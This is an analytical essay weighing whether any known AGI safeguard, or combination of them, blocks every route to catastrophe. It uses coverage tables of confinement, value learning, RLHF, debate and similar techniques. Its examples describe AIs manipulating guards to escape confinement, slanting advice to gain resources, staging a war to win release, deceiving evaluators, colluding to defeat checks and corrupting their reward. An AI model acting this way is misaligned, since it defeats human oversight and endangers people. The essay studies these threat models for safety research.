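# The argument that no known safeguard blocks every route to AGI catastrophe

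## What the argument claims and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, including ones new to it. A chess program that beats every human player is not an AGI, because it can only play chess. Many researchers have argued that people will build AGI and that it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. They and others have proposed responses such as laws and treaties, ways of confining the system, and methods for giving it goals acceptable to humans.

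In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposed responses to that risk and expressed some reservation about every group of them. The argument that no known safeguard blocks every route to catastrophe starts from findings like these. It claims that each response leaves some way for things to go wrong, that one way is enough, and that therefore none of the responses makes humanity safe. No single source gives the whole argument. The numbered steps below reconstruct it, taking much of the material on safeguards from the survey and the catalogues of what might go wrong from later authors.

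### The terms

Sotala and Yampolskiy call a risk catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. "Catastrophe" has that sense here, with human extinction as the extreme case. Turchin and Denkenberger's later catalogue of several dozen scenarios, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, counts only human extinction or the end of civilization. An epidemic that killed fifty million people would meet Sotala and Yampolskiy's threshold but not this stricter one.

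A house can illustrate the other terms. A burglar might force the front door, climb through a window, or talk a guest into letting him in. Each of these is a route, a chain of events that would end in the burglary if nothing stopped it. The door lock, the alarm and the neighbours' habit of watching the street are safeguards. For AGI, "safeguard" covers any proposed response to the risk, whether social (regulation), external to the system (confinement) or internal to it (its goals). A coverage gap is a route that a given safeguard, or set of safeguards, does not stop, as climbing through the window is for the door lock.

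Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. For example, a homeowner who finds a lock jammed learns nothing about whether the alarm works. But if two alarms are on the same electrical circuit, an owner who finds one dead in a power cut should expect the other to be dead too. If a lock and an alarm each fail on one night in ten, and fail independently, both fail on one night in a hundred. If they only ever fail together, both fail on one night in ten, so the second device adds no protection.

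### The argument in steps

1. Every known safeguard leaves at least one route to catastrophe open.
2. One open route can be enough for a catastrophe.
3. One developer who builds an unsafe AGI can be enough, whatever the other developers do.
4. One failure of a safeguard can be enough, because humanity may not get a second attempt.
5. Therefore no known safeguard makes humanity safe.

Steps 2 to 4 have different origins. The claim about routes comes from *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), in which Sotala wrote that several pathways might each be sufficient and that all of them need attention. The claim about developers goes back to the survey's requirement that nearly all AGIs be safe or unable to do considerable harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the reason for the claim about failures, which is that humanity cannot tolerate even one occurrence of a risk that threatens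 permanent failure.

Steps 1 and 2 by themselves imply the conclusion, step 5. Steps 3 and 4 also imply it, even if step 1 is false, because a safeguard that closed every route would not help if a developer left it out or if it broke. Finding a safeguard with no coverage gap would therefore not be enough to refute step 5.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "safe" means in step 5. The word "can" expresses only the possibility of a fatal gap, which is enough if "safe" means guaranteed against catastrophe. If "safe" means that the risk is low enough to accept, the argument also needs an estimate of how likely the open route is, and none of the five steps contains a probability.

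Two conclusions go beyond step 5. One is that catastrophe is overdetermined, which means that blocking any one route would still leave it likely. The other is that safety needs defense in depth, which means having several protections so that safety survives if some of them fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests this for general-purpose AI, using layers that overlap and are independent. Independence is a large assumption, as the example of the two alarms on one circuit shows.

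### The survey behind the first step

The survey began as a public draft by Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, issued it as a technical report in 2013 under two of those names. In the blog post announcing the report, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala said it had 82 pages and over 250 references and called it the first comprehensive survey of the field. MIRI said it was publishing the report itself because the text was too long for a journal, but *Physica Scripta* published a 33-page version on 19 December 2014, in its 2015 volume.

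Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted to survey the field for newcomers and veterans. They first give two reasons AGI might be dangerous. Society may hand over more and more of its work and decisions to machines until it cannot easily take them back, or AGIs may suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. They then sort the proposed responses into three classes.

Societal proposals act on people and institutions. They include doing nothing, integrating AGIs into the legal and economic system, regulating research, enhancing human abilities, and giving up the technology. External constraints act on an AGI from outside. Developers might confine it to an environment from which it cannot communicate without permission, or use other AGIs to police it. Internal constraints, the largest class, are part of the system's design. They include Oracle AI (a system that only answers questions), value learning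 (designing a system to infer what people want and pursue it), architectures modelled on the human mind, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program has some property), and deliberate motivational weaknesses, such as goals that are very easy to satisfy.

The survey lists doing nothing as a proposal because it covers every response that people had put forward, including the suggestion that human extinction would not matter. The number of proposals therefore overstates the number of serious attempts to stop a catastrophe, and the failure of proposals that were never meant to stop one does not support the first step of the argument.

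The three classes divide into thirteen groups, and each group ends with a passage of a paragraph or two headed "our view". In these passages Sotala and Yampolskiy dismiss some groups and recommend others with reservations. Their conclusion adds that even promising proposals such as confinement do not solve AGI risk as a whole. The "our view" passages are the survey's main contribution to step 1. They are informed opinions, based on reading and reasoning about systems that did not exist. Sotala and Yampolskiy present them as brief commentary on other people's work and warn that they have no final answers.

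The survey ends with a table that lists the proposals by class, but the table doesn't include routes to catastrophe or show whether any proposal would block them. The argument relies on a coverage table with safeguards as rows and routes as columns. Readers have to assemble that table themselves from the survey's verdicts and from catalogues of routes, most of which came later.

Step 1 is also about every *known* safeguard, and the survey lists only proposals known when it was written. Sotala thought in 2013 that it included at least every major kind of proposal. The published paper is more careful, describing its list as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. According to a footnote, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came out too late for the survey to include its additional proposals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs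 steer its training, came later still and is now a standard part of training many language models. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven more recent methods, including this one, and found that each might fail under at least one condition. Their paper extends the support for step 1 to newer safeguards, although it too covers only a sample.

### Where the routes come from

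Sotala supplied some of the routes himself. In his posts of 2016 he was answering critics who held that arguments for AI risk need a long series of events, each of which has to happen: the AI must escape, then grow powerful, then do so fast enough that nobody notices. He replied that the scenarios are disjunctive, joined by "or" where the critics saw only "and". Drawing on the survey, he described four ways in which AIs might gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

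- Hardware runs ahead of software, so that whoever finds the right algorithm can at once run thousands or millions of AIs on cheap machines.
- Intelligent machines design faster machines, which design faster ones in turn.
- An AI works out how to make a smarter AI, and the smarter AI repeats the step.
- Society automates one task after another until AIs control large parts of it.

He added that these do not exclude one another and that the first three can reinforce each other, so the four entries are not four separate chances of disaster. They are also not complete routes, since an AI with a decisive advantage still has to use it to do something terrible. Two years later Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, again warned against dwelling on the single story in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent,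 escapes and takes over the world.

Other catalogues classify the routes differently. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how a system becomes dangerous. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks that took his scheme as its starting point, summarises the scheme along two dimensions. The system becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and the cause is someone's intent, someone's mistake, the system's environment, or the system itself. This gives eight categories, each describing how a route begins. Turchin and Denkenberger follow their scenarios to the end and classify them by the AI's power and by who or what brings about the disaster.

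Such a catalogue does not quite match the survey in scope. Sotala and Yampolskiy concentrate on AGIs that behave in unexpected and harmful ways despite their owners' good intentions. Turchin and Denkenberger include bioterrorists who use narrow AI, which is capable in only one domain. A design for a safe AGI does not stop a terrorist with a narrow program, so that cell in the coverage table is a gap. The gap is real, but it is not one of the survey's findings. It appears only when someone checks a safeguard against a danger that its inventors were not addressing, and a table with many such cells will make the safeguards look worse at their intended job than they are.

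*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) proposes taking the published pathways to AGI catastrophe one at a time and looking for methods that would eliminate each or make it less probable. Some methods come up repeatedly, and some pathways require new ones. The expected result is a set of methods that covers most of the pathways, though some may be left without sufficient methods.

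### Three strengths of the conclusion

"No known safeguard makes humanity safe" can carry any of three claims:

- No single known safeguard suffices.
- No combination of known safeguards suffices.
- Catastrophe is likely.

Even if no single safeguard blocks every route to catastrophe, several together might, and a route left open may never be taken. A lock alone does not secure a house with an open window, but a lock and bars on the window might. A house with neither may go fifty years without a burglary because nobody tries.

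The first claim has the most support. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single simple strategy will prevent all their scenarios, and Dung and Mai hold that no single technique guarantees a sufficiently high level of safety. But the claim is not logically necessary. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, the discussion of Sotala's posts on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reasoned that with so many different scenarios almost no single intervention could stop them all, and then named two exceptions: destroying all computers, and creating, as soon as possible, a single AI with friendly goals that controls the world. Hardly anyone would choose the first, and the second assumes that somebody has solved the problem of giving an AI the right goals. If the claim holds, it holds for safeguards that people know how to build and would be willing to use.

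None of these writers asserts the second claim. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that the best course may be to pursue several proposals at once, which they would be unlikely to suggest if they thought every combination must fail. The 2019 paper comes closest, but it says only that there *may* be pathways left over at the end of the list. Defense in depth is a sensible response to the first claim, but it can provide safety only if the second is false.

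Overdetermination requires something like the third claim, which a list of routes cannot establish. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probabilities of their scenarios to future work. A critic in the LessWrong discussion complained that Sotala's scenarios omit everything humans might do in response, and compared them to a martial arts demonstration in which the attacker throws one punch and then stands frozen. The reply was that one first works out what would happen without intervention and then looks for the points where intervention would help. That is a fair defense of the method, but it means the scenarios leave out human responses, and the actual likelihood of catastrophe depends on how good those responses are. Another participant had asked for a map of the ways AI could go right, and was told that the survey could serve as one, with each proposed response read as a separate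 way to succeed.

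## How to set safeguards against routes in a table

Building the coverage table requires choosing its rows and columns, deciding what a cell entry means, and then filling the cells from the reasons Sotala and Yampolskiy give. The early choices greatly affect how many gaps appear.

### Choosing the rows, the columns and the entries

The rows should be the strongest proposed safeguards, because the failure of weak ones proves little. Sotala and Yampolskiy pick out eight proposals as promising or important: confinement, Oracle AI, motivational weaknesses, regulation, human enhancement, value learning, human-like architecture and formal verification. The ninth row is the AGI Nanny, which they thought had promise but might not work. This system, somewhat more intelligent than humans, would watch over the Earth and stop anyone from developing a more advanced AGI until people had had time to design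 one properly. The table leaves out proposals that they reject, such as outlawing AGI or programming it with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

The columns come from difficulties that they raise repeatedly:

- The system has harmful goals. Indifference to human survival is enough, and the AGI need not be hostile.
- The system outgrows its constraints, because it becomes more capable than whoever set them.
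- People loosen the constraints under competition, since a freer system is more useful.
- Another developer builds an unsafe AGI.
- A fast takeoff leaves no time for correction. In the survey's "hard takeoff", an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less.

These routes overlap, since an AGI that outgrows its constraints is a danger mainly if its goals are harmful.

An entry could mean that the safeguard stops the route, makes it less likely, or does nothing. The table in Kristen Carlson's *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* shows why the difference matters. ItBlists the measures needed for each pathway, drawn from eleven that rely mostly on blockchains (tamper-resistant records held on many computers at once). Sabotage by an impostor needs one measure, secure identity checks, while sabotage by somebody with legitimate access needs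 nine others. AI built for crime needs all eleven, with a note that there is sometimes no solution. But Carlson uses "ensuring" safety to mean making a dangerous pathway as unlikely as possible, so even a long list of measures does not mean that the route is closed. The eleven measures also came out of working through the pathways, so it is unsurprising that the two match well.

The table below uses four entries:

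- "Stops if it works" means that the safeguard would close the route if people managed to build it as intended.
- "Reduces" means that the survey contains a reason to expect the route to become less likely.
- "Open" means that it contains a reason why the safeguard would fail and none why it would help.
- "Varies" means that the answer depends on the version of the proposal.

A blank cell means that Sotala and Yampolskiy do not address that combination. Most of the reasons are theirs, but the columns and one-word entries are a reconstruction, and another reader might fill in some cells differently.

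| Safeguard | Harmful goals | Outgrows constraints | Constraints loosened under competition | Another developer's unsafe AGI | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | reduces | open | open | reduces | |
| Oracle AI | reduces | open | open | open | |
| Motivational weaknesses | reduces | reduces | open | open | reduces |
| Regulation | reduces | | reduces | reduces | |
| Human enhancement | reduces | reduces | reduces | reduces | |
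| Value learning | stops if it works | stops if it works | | varies | varies |
| Human-like architecture | reduces | open | open | open | |
| Formal verification | reduces | reduces | | | reduces |
| AGI Nanny | open | | | stops if it works | open |

### The reasons behind the entries

Confinement does not change an AGI's goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy still value it as a first line of defense, because an AGI that a team builds unexpectedly may be too limited to escape. They report an apparent consensus that external constraints are useless against truly superintelligent systems. People have to communicate with an AGI to use it, and one that understands human psychology could manipulate them. The entry under competition is "open" because there is economic pressure to release AGIs.

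The entry for other developers is hard to decide. Confinement does not prevent anyone else from building an unsafe AGI, and it would solve the problem only if every successful project adopted it. But the survey recommends cheap, ready-made confinement software because even teams sceptical about safety might install it, which is a reason to expect some reduction in risk. The recommendation is cautious, since a team running elementary confinement might think it had done enough.

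An Oracle AI is safer than a freely acting AGI as long as it only answers questions, but its answers can also do harm. An oracle might slant its advice to get more computing power, which would help it answer more accurately later. It might also propose a plan that no human can understand well enough to check. The cell for competition is decisive, because Sotala and Yampolskiy think that people could turn an oracle into a freely acting AGI fairly easily and that many would have an incentive to do so. Traders already let algorithms act within fractions of a second, too fast for a human to approve each trade. The survey also reports Holden Karnofsky's more hopeful idea that the first team with a purely calculating oracle could use it to become powerful enough to prevent other AGIs, but its conclusion still lists Oracle AI among the proposals that do not stop others from building unsafe systems.

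Motivational weaknesses work better against a system that has outgrown its constraints. If an AGI gets nearly its maximum reward for continuing to cooperate, it has little to gain from attacking humans, even if it is sure it would win. But it would also have a reason to hide any misbehaviour. A limit on the speed of self-improvement directly addresses a fast takeoff, although a system might evade it by creating a copy of itself without the limit. In an arms race, developers would have a considerable incentive to remove such weaknesses.

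Regulation and human enhancement never get "open" or "stops" in the table. Review boards could restrict dangerous research and encourage work on safety, and a treaty could restrain an arms race. But an AGI project is much harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme, and a single nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe. Human enhancement mainly means uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Uploaded researchers who ran far faster than everyone else might have time to work on safety without sacrificing it for speed. Uploads might also help control unsafe AGIs until somebody developed safe ones. But Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AGIs to outpace uploads eventually, and they note that research on uploading might produce an AGI first.

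Value learning is the only row with "stops if it works" against harmful goals. The survey rates it the most reliable way to make freely acting AGIs safe, and an AGI that is safe when acting freely does not need constraints that it might outgrow. But it may be impossible to define the process formally or run it on a real computer. The two "varies" entries reflect differences among versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AGI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. On one account that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, this means building a single superintelligent AGI that takes control of the world, which would prevent rivals from running unsafe systems. In another version, AGIs work out human values with people. That version would fail in a hard takeoff, because the AGIs would take control before they had learned the right values.

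A human-like AGI might pick up human values, but a small departure from the human pattern could change them, and later modifications could disrupt whatever kept them stable. Even intact human values might not make it safe, because humans have a long record of abusing power. Builders would also have reasons to choose less human-like designs, which may be more efficient and could outcompete human-like ones.

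Formal verification would let an AGI prove, before it changes its own program, that the change leaves its goals intact. This matters most when nobody will be able to correct the system afterwards, so the table lists verification as "reduces" under fast takeoff. Verification doesn't supply good goals, and a proof guarantees nothing if its assumptions are false. Cryptographers have proved many protocols secure, but attackers have broken some implementations because they didn't work the way the proofs assumed.

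The AGI Nanny is meant to stop other developers. But its developers would have to specify its goals precisely, and it is unclear whether that is easier than specifying the goals of any other AGI. A rapidly self-improving AGI might also be easier to build than a deliberately limited one, in which case the Nanny could come too late.

### What the filled table supports

If a coverage gap is a route that a safeguard does not stop, all nine rows have at least one, and the table supports the argument's first step. If a gap is a route that a safeguard does nothing about, the support is weaker, because only five rows have a cell marked "open": confinement, Oracle AI, motivational weaknesses, human-like architecture and the AGI Nanny. Regulation, human enhancement and formal verification make each route they affect less likely without closing it, and the doubtful cells for value learning depend on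 the version of value learning. Eleven of the forty-five cells are blank. These are unanswered questions, so a critic who counts them as gaps is making a claim that is not in the survey.

### How later catalogues change the columns

Yampolskiy's taxonomy includes people who mean harm as well as the well-meaning owners in the survey, and he considers an AI made malevolent on purpose the hardest kind to defend against. His examples change several cells in the table. Value learning might prevent a designer's mistake about goals, but a hacker could later flip one sign in the program and turn a system for curing cancer into one that maximises cancer cases. Confinement might hold an AGI until activists who believe machines should be free break in and release it. Yampolskiy thinks people could do little about deliberate misuse once AIs are widespread, unless an early and benevolent superintelligence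 prevented the development of malevolent ones.

Yampolskiy's eight categories would make poor columns as they stand. Most of the problems fit several categories, and he put each where he thought it most likely to occur. He finds the line between before and after deployment very blurry for self-improving systems. Some of the entries are also far from catastrophic, such as IBM's Watson program picking up swear words from bad data. *The AI risk repository*, which chose his scheme partly because it was simple and highly cited, illustrates a pathway with a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. A column based on that example would show how well safeguards prevent a harm far short of ten million deaths. Yampolskiy doesn't fill in any cells and refers readers to the survey for solutions.

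Turchin and Denkenberger divide the columns by stage of development: "narrow AI", "young AI", which is slightly above human level and still has to fight for its survival, and "mature AI", which has taken over the Earth. The division matters because a safeguard may work at one stage and be irrelevant at another. They expect that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not apply to narrow AI, since narrow AI depends mainly on humans. Confinement can restrain a young AI in a laboratory, but not one that has escaped and is hiding on the internet.

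Two of their scenarios also need an entry that the table lacks, "makes the route more likely". In one, a confined AI stages a nuclear war so that its operators will release it to help them. This danger would not exist without the confinement. In the other, AI arrives too late to prevent another disaster, such as a wave of engineered pandemics, and strict regulation could cause that delay. The survey has a similar case, in which limits on research in one country give others a reason to develop AGI faster.

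Turchin and Denkenberger base their conclusion that AI safety has no one simple solution on what they call the extent of the list. Length alone does not establish this, because one measure may deal with many scenarios. They observe that a benevolent AI, an AI that maximises paperclips and an AI that maximises smiling faces would behave almost identically while young, since each would first need power and security. A measure that caught young AIs seizing power would therefore cover several entries at once. The differences between stages support the conclusion better, as do conflicts between scenarios, such as when delaying AI blocks some routes but makes another more likely. These grounds justify the conclusion that no one simple solution exists, but Turchin and Denkenberger have not shown that a complicated one is impossible.

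Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, turns each column into a sequence of steps. For biological weapons, developers release an AI tool for designing organisms, and a malicious user designs a pathogen with it, produces the pathogen and releases it. Measures early in the sequence would limit what the tool can do, and later ones would make a pandemic less likely or less severe. A safeguard can therefore fail to block the start of a route but still block a later step, which a single cell cannot show. The best point to intervene also differs between routes. Chin puts most measures against a sudden loss of control early, such as halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Most measures against a gradual loss of control have to come late, because that route begins with capable systems that people want.

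Chin also links measures to features that several risks share. Customer identity checks apply to any deliberate misuse, and maps of how AI agents interact apply to any risk that involves many agents, so one measure can serve several columns. The six risks include environmental damage from data centres and war brought on by a race to develop AI. Neither needs an AGI, and nobody proposed confinement or value learning to deal with them. Chin defines catastrophe as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order, which is looser than the survey's definition. Chin illustrates each risk with a single scenario, and the one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction.

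### How finely to divide the routes

The choice of columns can decide the result in advance. If a column is labelled "the AGI talks a guard into releasing it", confinement leaves that route open by definition. Anyone can create a gap for any safeguard that might fail by listing its failure as a route. Yampolskiy lists a cosmic ray flipping the one bit on which an AI's friendliness depends, though he calls this highly unlikely. None of the nine safeguards would stop it, so that column alone would put a gap in every row.

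If a safeguard has a 90 percent chance of closing any given route, independently of the others, its chance of closing all of five routes is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With forty routes the chance falls to 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent, so almost every such safeguard will show a gap. But if the forty are the same five routes cut into eight pieces each, and the safeguard deals with all the pieces of a route alike, the chance is still 59 percent. Dividing routes more finely exposes new gaps only where a safeguard works against one piece of a route and fails against another.

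A column that combines several routes can hide a safeguard's gaps. If the table had a single column for "AGI causes a catastrophe", confinement would be marked "reduces", and readers would not see that it is useless against a superintelligence. The nine-by-five table has this fault in its column for harmful goals, which covers both designers who make mistakes and designers who want a weapon. Splitting that column would show that value learning does not stop both, because a designer who wants a weapon will not use it.

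A reasonable rule is to split a column when some safeguard would work better against one half than the other and both halves are likely enough to matter. Applying this rule requires at least rough probabilities for the routes, which none of these catalogues provides. Without them, we can't infer much from the number of gaps in a table. It is more useful to know which routes are open and how plausible they are.

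### Old entries, missing rows and missing columns

The survey's verdicts date from 2014 and concern systems that nobody had built. Sotala and Yampolskiy dismissed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward, because it would be safe only while humans could keep the AGI from taking rewards against their will. Four years later, Everitt, Lea and Hutter judged it the most promising framework for developing AGI in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. The objection may still be right, and their review describes several ways such a system might seize or corrupt its own reward. But developers had not avoided the method, so a table without a row for making it safe was already out of date.

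The 2018 review contains several candidates for new rows. One is learning a reward function from people who compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour, an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another is debate, in which two systems point out flaws in each other's suggestions so that a human can judge between them. A third is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Dung and Mai's table of alignment techniques covers some of the newer rows.

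Some of the newer proposals came with experiments. In one that Everitt and colleagues describe, researchers trained a neural network on human-labelled examples to detect and block dangerous actions. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. Another group formally verified the behaviour of neural networks with 300 units. This evidence is better than opinion, but it comes from small systems, so nobody can fill in a table entry for AGI directly from it.

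A table of known routes cannot include those nobody has thought of. Turchin and Denkenberger think it likely that their catalogue is missing some of the most serious scenarios, and they deliberately left out others to avoid giving terrorists ideas. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the biggest safety problem may be one nobody has thought of. It might be easy to solve, but people do not take measures against a problem they don't know about. A safeguard marked "stops" against every route in the table could therefore still fail. Such a table also undervalues safeguards such as corrigibility, which is meant to let people fix mistakes they did not foresee.

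## Whether a gap in every safeguard means a gap in all of them together

Even if every safeguard misses at least one route, it does not follow that some route gets past all of them. The safeguards may miss different routes, so that at least one safeguard blocks each route. Moving from "for every safeguard there is a route it misses" to "there is a route that every safeguard misses" is called a quantifier-shift fallacy, because it swaps the order of the quantifiers "every" and "there is". Lee's *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy* gives the example of a university where every class has a teacher, which does not imply that one teacher takes every class. The reverse inference is valid, since if one route gets past every safeguard, then every safeguard misses at least that route.

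A toy case with three routes and three safeguards shows the difference.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard 1 | stops | stops | misses |
| Safeguard 2 | misses | stops | stops |
| Safeguard 3 | stops | misses | stops |

Each safeguard misses one route, but any two together stop all three routes. For example, Safeguard 1 misses only route C, which both of the others stop.

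The number of gaps is a poor guide to how well a set of safeguards works. If there are three routes to catastrophe (A, B and C), three safeguards that each stop a different route have six gaps among them but together stop every route. Three safeguards that each stop only A and B have three gaps, but none of them stops C. In a table with a row for each safeguard and a column for each route, the columns show whether the set stops every route, while the rows show only whether any safeguard would be enough alone.

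### What would make the stronger conclusion follow

The argument needs a further premise to get from "no single known safeguard suffices" to "no combination of known safeguards suffices". That premise could be that there is a route no known safeguard does anything about. But in the nine-by-five table drawn from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, each of the five routes has at least one safeguard that would stop it or make it less likely.

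In July 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI came close to claiming that no known safeguard blocks one particular route to catastrophe. He was worried about a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. He reviewed a series of research plans and argued that nearly all of them fail to address this. Training an AGI to be truthful, for example, works only if somebody can keep a highly capable system aimed at truth, or at any chosen goal, through the turn. Another plan is to train a companion system that reports what the AGI knows, but the AGI's concepts might abruptly become unreadable to the companion. Eric Drexler's idea of splitting AI into narrow services is an attempt to avoid the problem, but Soares expected somebody to build an undivided system that would end the world before the services could save it. He made a partial exception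 for John Wentworth, who suspected that all minds form concepts in a common format that people could learn to read. Soares thought this would address the problem if it worked, but he doubted that it would.

Soares claims that many plans share one weakness, which bears more directly on combinations than another list of separate weaknesses would. But this is one person's judgement. He wrote both sides of each dialogue himself, warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways, and said he was not attempting full arguments. The column also matters only if sharp left turns happen, and he acknowledged that some people doubt they will.

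Safeguards that cannot be used together would also leave a gap. In the toy case, if every pair of safeguards clashes, developers can use only one at a time, and a route stays open whichever they choose. If only safeguards 1 and 2 clash, developers can still use 1 and 3. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) addresses a version of this problem for ordinary machine-learning models, which need protection against risks to security, privacy and fairness at the same time. A defense against one of these risks may change how susceptible a model is to another, and combining defenses may weaken each of them. The paper offers a way to predict whether existing defenses will work together unmodified, without running resource-intensive experiments. These defenses are very different from confinement or value learning, but the same caution applies to any coverage table. Combining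 two rows only predicts which routes the two safeguards would block together, and somebody has to check that each still works alongside the other.

The remaining possibility is that safeguards only make a route less likely. In the nine-by-five table, no safeguard is rated "stops if it works" against developers who loosen constraints under competition. Regulation and human enhancement each make this route less likely, and together they might reduce the risk further, but some would remain. On that evidence, no combination of the nine guarantees safety, though one might still make the risk low enough to accept, depending on whether its safeguards tend to fail together.

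### Seven techniques against seven failure modes

A table by Dung and Mai can be used to check, for more recent proposals, whether a gap in each safeguard means a gap in all of them together. In their October 2025 preprint, they examined how far AI alignment techniques fail under the same conditions, a question that to their knowledge nobody had treated on its own. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 has the same table and conclusions.

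They chose seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people's ratings steer the training.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI does some or all of the rating, following principles that people have written down.
- Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
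- AI debate: training rewards whichever of two opposing systems wins over a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns of activity inside a neural network that go with concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions, with its uncertainty made explicit, but does not pursue goals of its own.
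- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, developers train a stronger AI on the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

By a failure mode they mean any condition that gives a technique a more than negligible chance of not keeping people safe. They considered seven of these too:

- Cost: developers cannot or will not pay the "safety tax", which is often a loss of performance.
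- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: systems develop a strong tendency, early in training, to pretend that they share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat safeguards in which one AI checks another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Betley and colleagues caused this by training models to write insecure code.
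- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: what a system learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table below, "gap" means that the technique has the failure mode and "holds" means that it does not.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
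|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | gap | gap | holds | gap | gap | gap |
| RLAIF | holds | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| Debate | unclear | gap | holds | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | gap | holds | holds | holds | gap |
| Scientist AI | gap | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
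| Iterated amplification | gap | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | gap |

The entries rest more on argument than on experiment. RLHF has a gap under capability because people cannot reliably rate statements whose truth they cannot assess. It holds under collusion because people provide the training signal directly, so the model has no AI evaluator to collude with. RLAIF does have an AI evaluator. As far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has shown that RLAIF works when the evaluator is much weaker than the model it rates, so a sudden jump in ability could break it. Weak-to-strong generalization has the same problem if one generation of AI is too far behind the next to supervise it.

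Formal results suggest that debate, if it works, lets honest debaters expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned. But a human still has to follow the arguments, which may be impossible if the debaters are far more intelligent, just as gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format. Researchers apply representation engineering after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that learned to deceive early might trick them when they inspect it. Training the model on what they find could also make it better at deceiving instead of making it honest.

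Scientist AI withstands deception for a different reason. Deceiving people arguably requires goals, and the system is supposed to have none. Its weakness is that, for the foreseeable future, it would probably be much less capable than conventionally trained models. Iterated amplification takes a lot of human work because a person has to break down every task.

### Where the text and the table disagree

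The table lists iterated amplification as working under both deception and collusion, but according to the accompanying text, AIs working on different subtasks may deceive people or collude with one another. Dung and Mai also later name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception might not defeat. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four gaps instead of two. Dung and Mai's claim that iterated amplification and Scientist AI have the fewest failure modes would then be wrong about iterated amplification, because representation engineering has only two.

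Two other rows have smaller mismatches. The table marks Scientist AI as unclear under capability, but the text concludes that capability is a failure mode. A system built without goals might develop them as it became more capable, or it might manipulate people or be misused. For representation engineering, the table and the detailed analysis both include a gap under generalization, but one sentence in the discussion omits it.

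### The pair that fills every column

Every row of the table has a gap, but no column consists only of gaps. At least one of Scientist AI and representation engineering holds in each of the seven columns. Representation engineering holds under cost, capability and collusion, where Scientist AI has a gap or an unclear entry. Scientist AI holds under deception and generalization, where representation engineering has its gaps. The mismatches between the text and the table do not affect this result.

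Of the twenty-one possible pairs, only Scientist AI and representation engineering together cover every column. Any complete set has to include Scientist AI, because it is the only technique that holds under generalization, and representation engineering is the only other technique that covers every column Scientist AI misses. Like the toy case, the table therefore appears to show a gap in every safeguard but none in the pair. There are three reasons to doubt that the pair would work.

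One entry of "holds" is not enough in the cost column, as it can be in the others, because developers must be able to afford the whole set of techniques. If representation engineering catches a fault that Scientist AI would have missed, it has made up for a weakness in Scientist AI. But if developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI, they won't deploy it, however cheap representation engineering is.

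Without the two expensive techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, five rows remain, and all five have a gap under generalization. That column is now empty, so the stronger conclusion does follow for these techniques if a developer is unwilling to accept the safety tax. This is an adoption gap, meaning the risk left because some developer does not use a safeguard that would have worked. More money or different incentives could close it. Dung and Mai think that private AI companies are unlikely to accept the tax because they would fall behind their competitors, and they suggest that publicly financed projects with large resources might do so instead.

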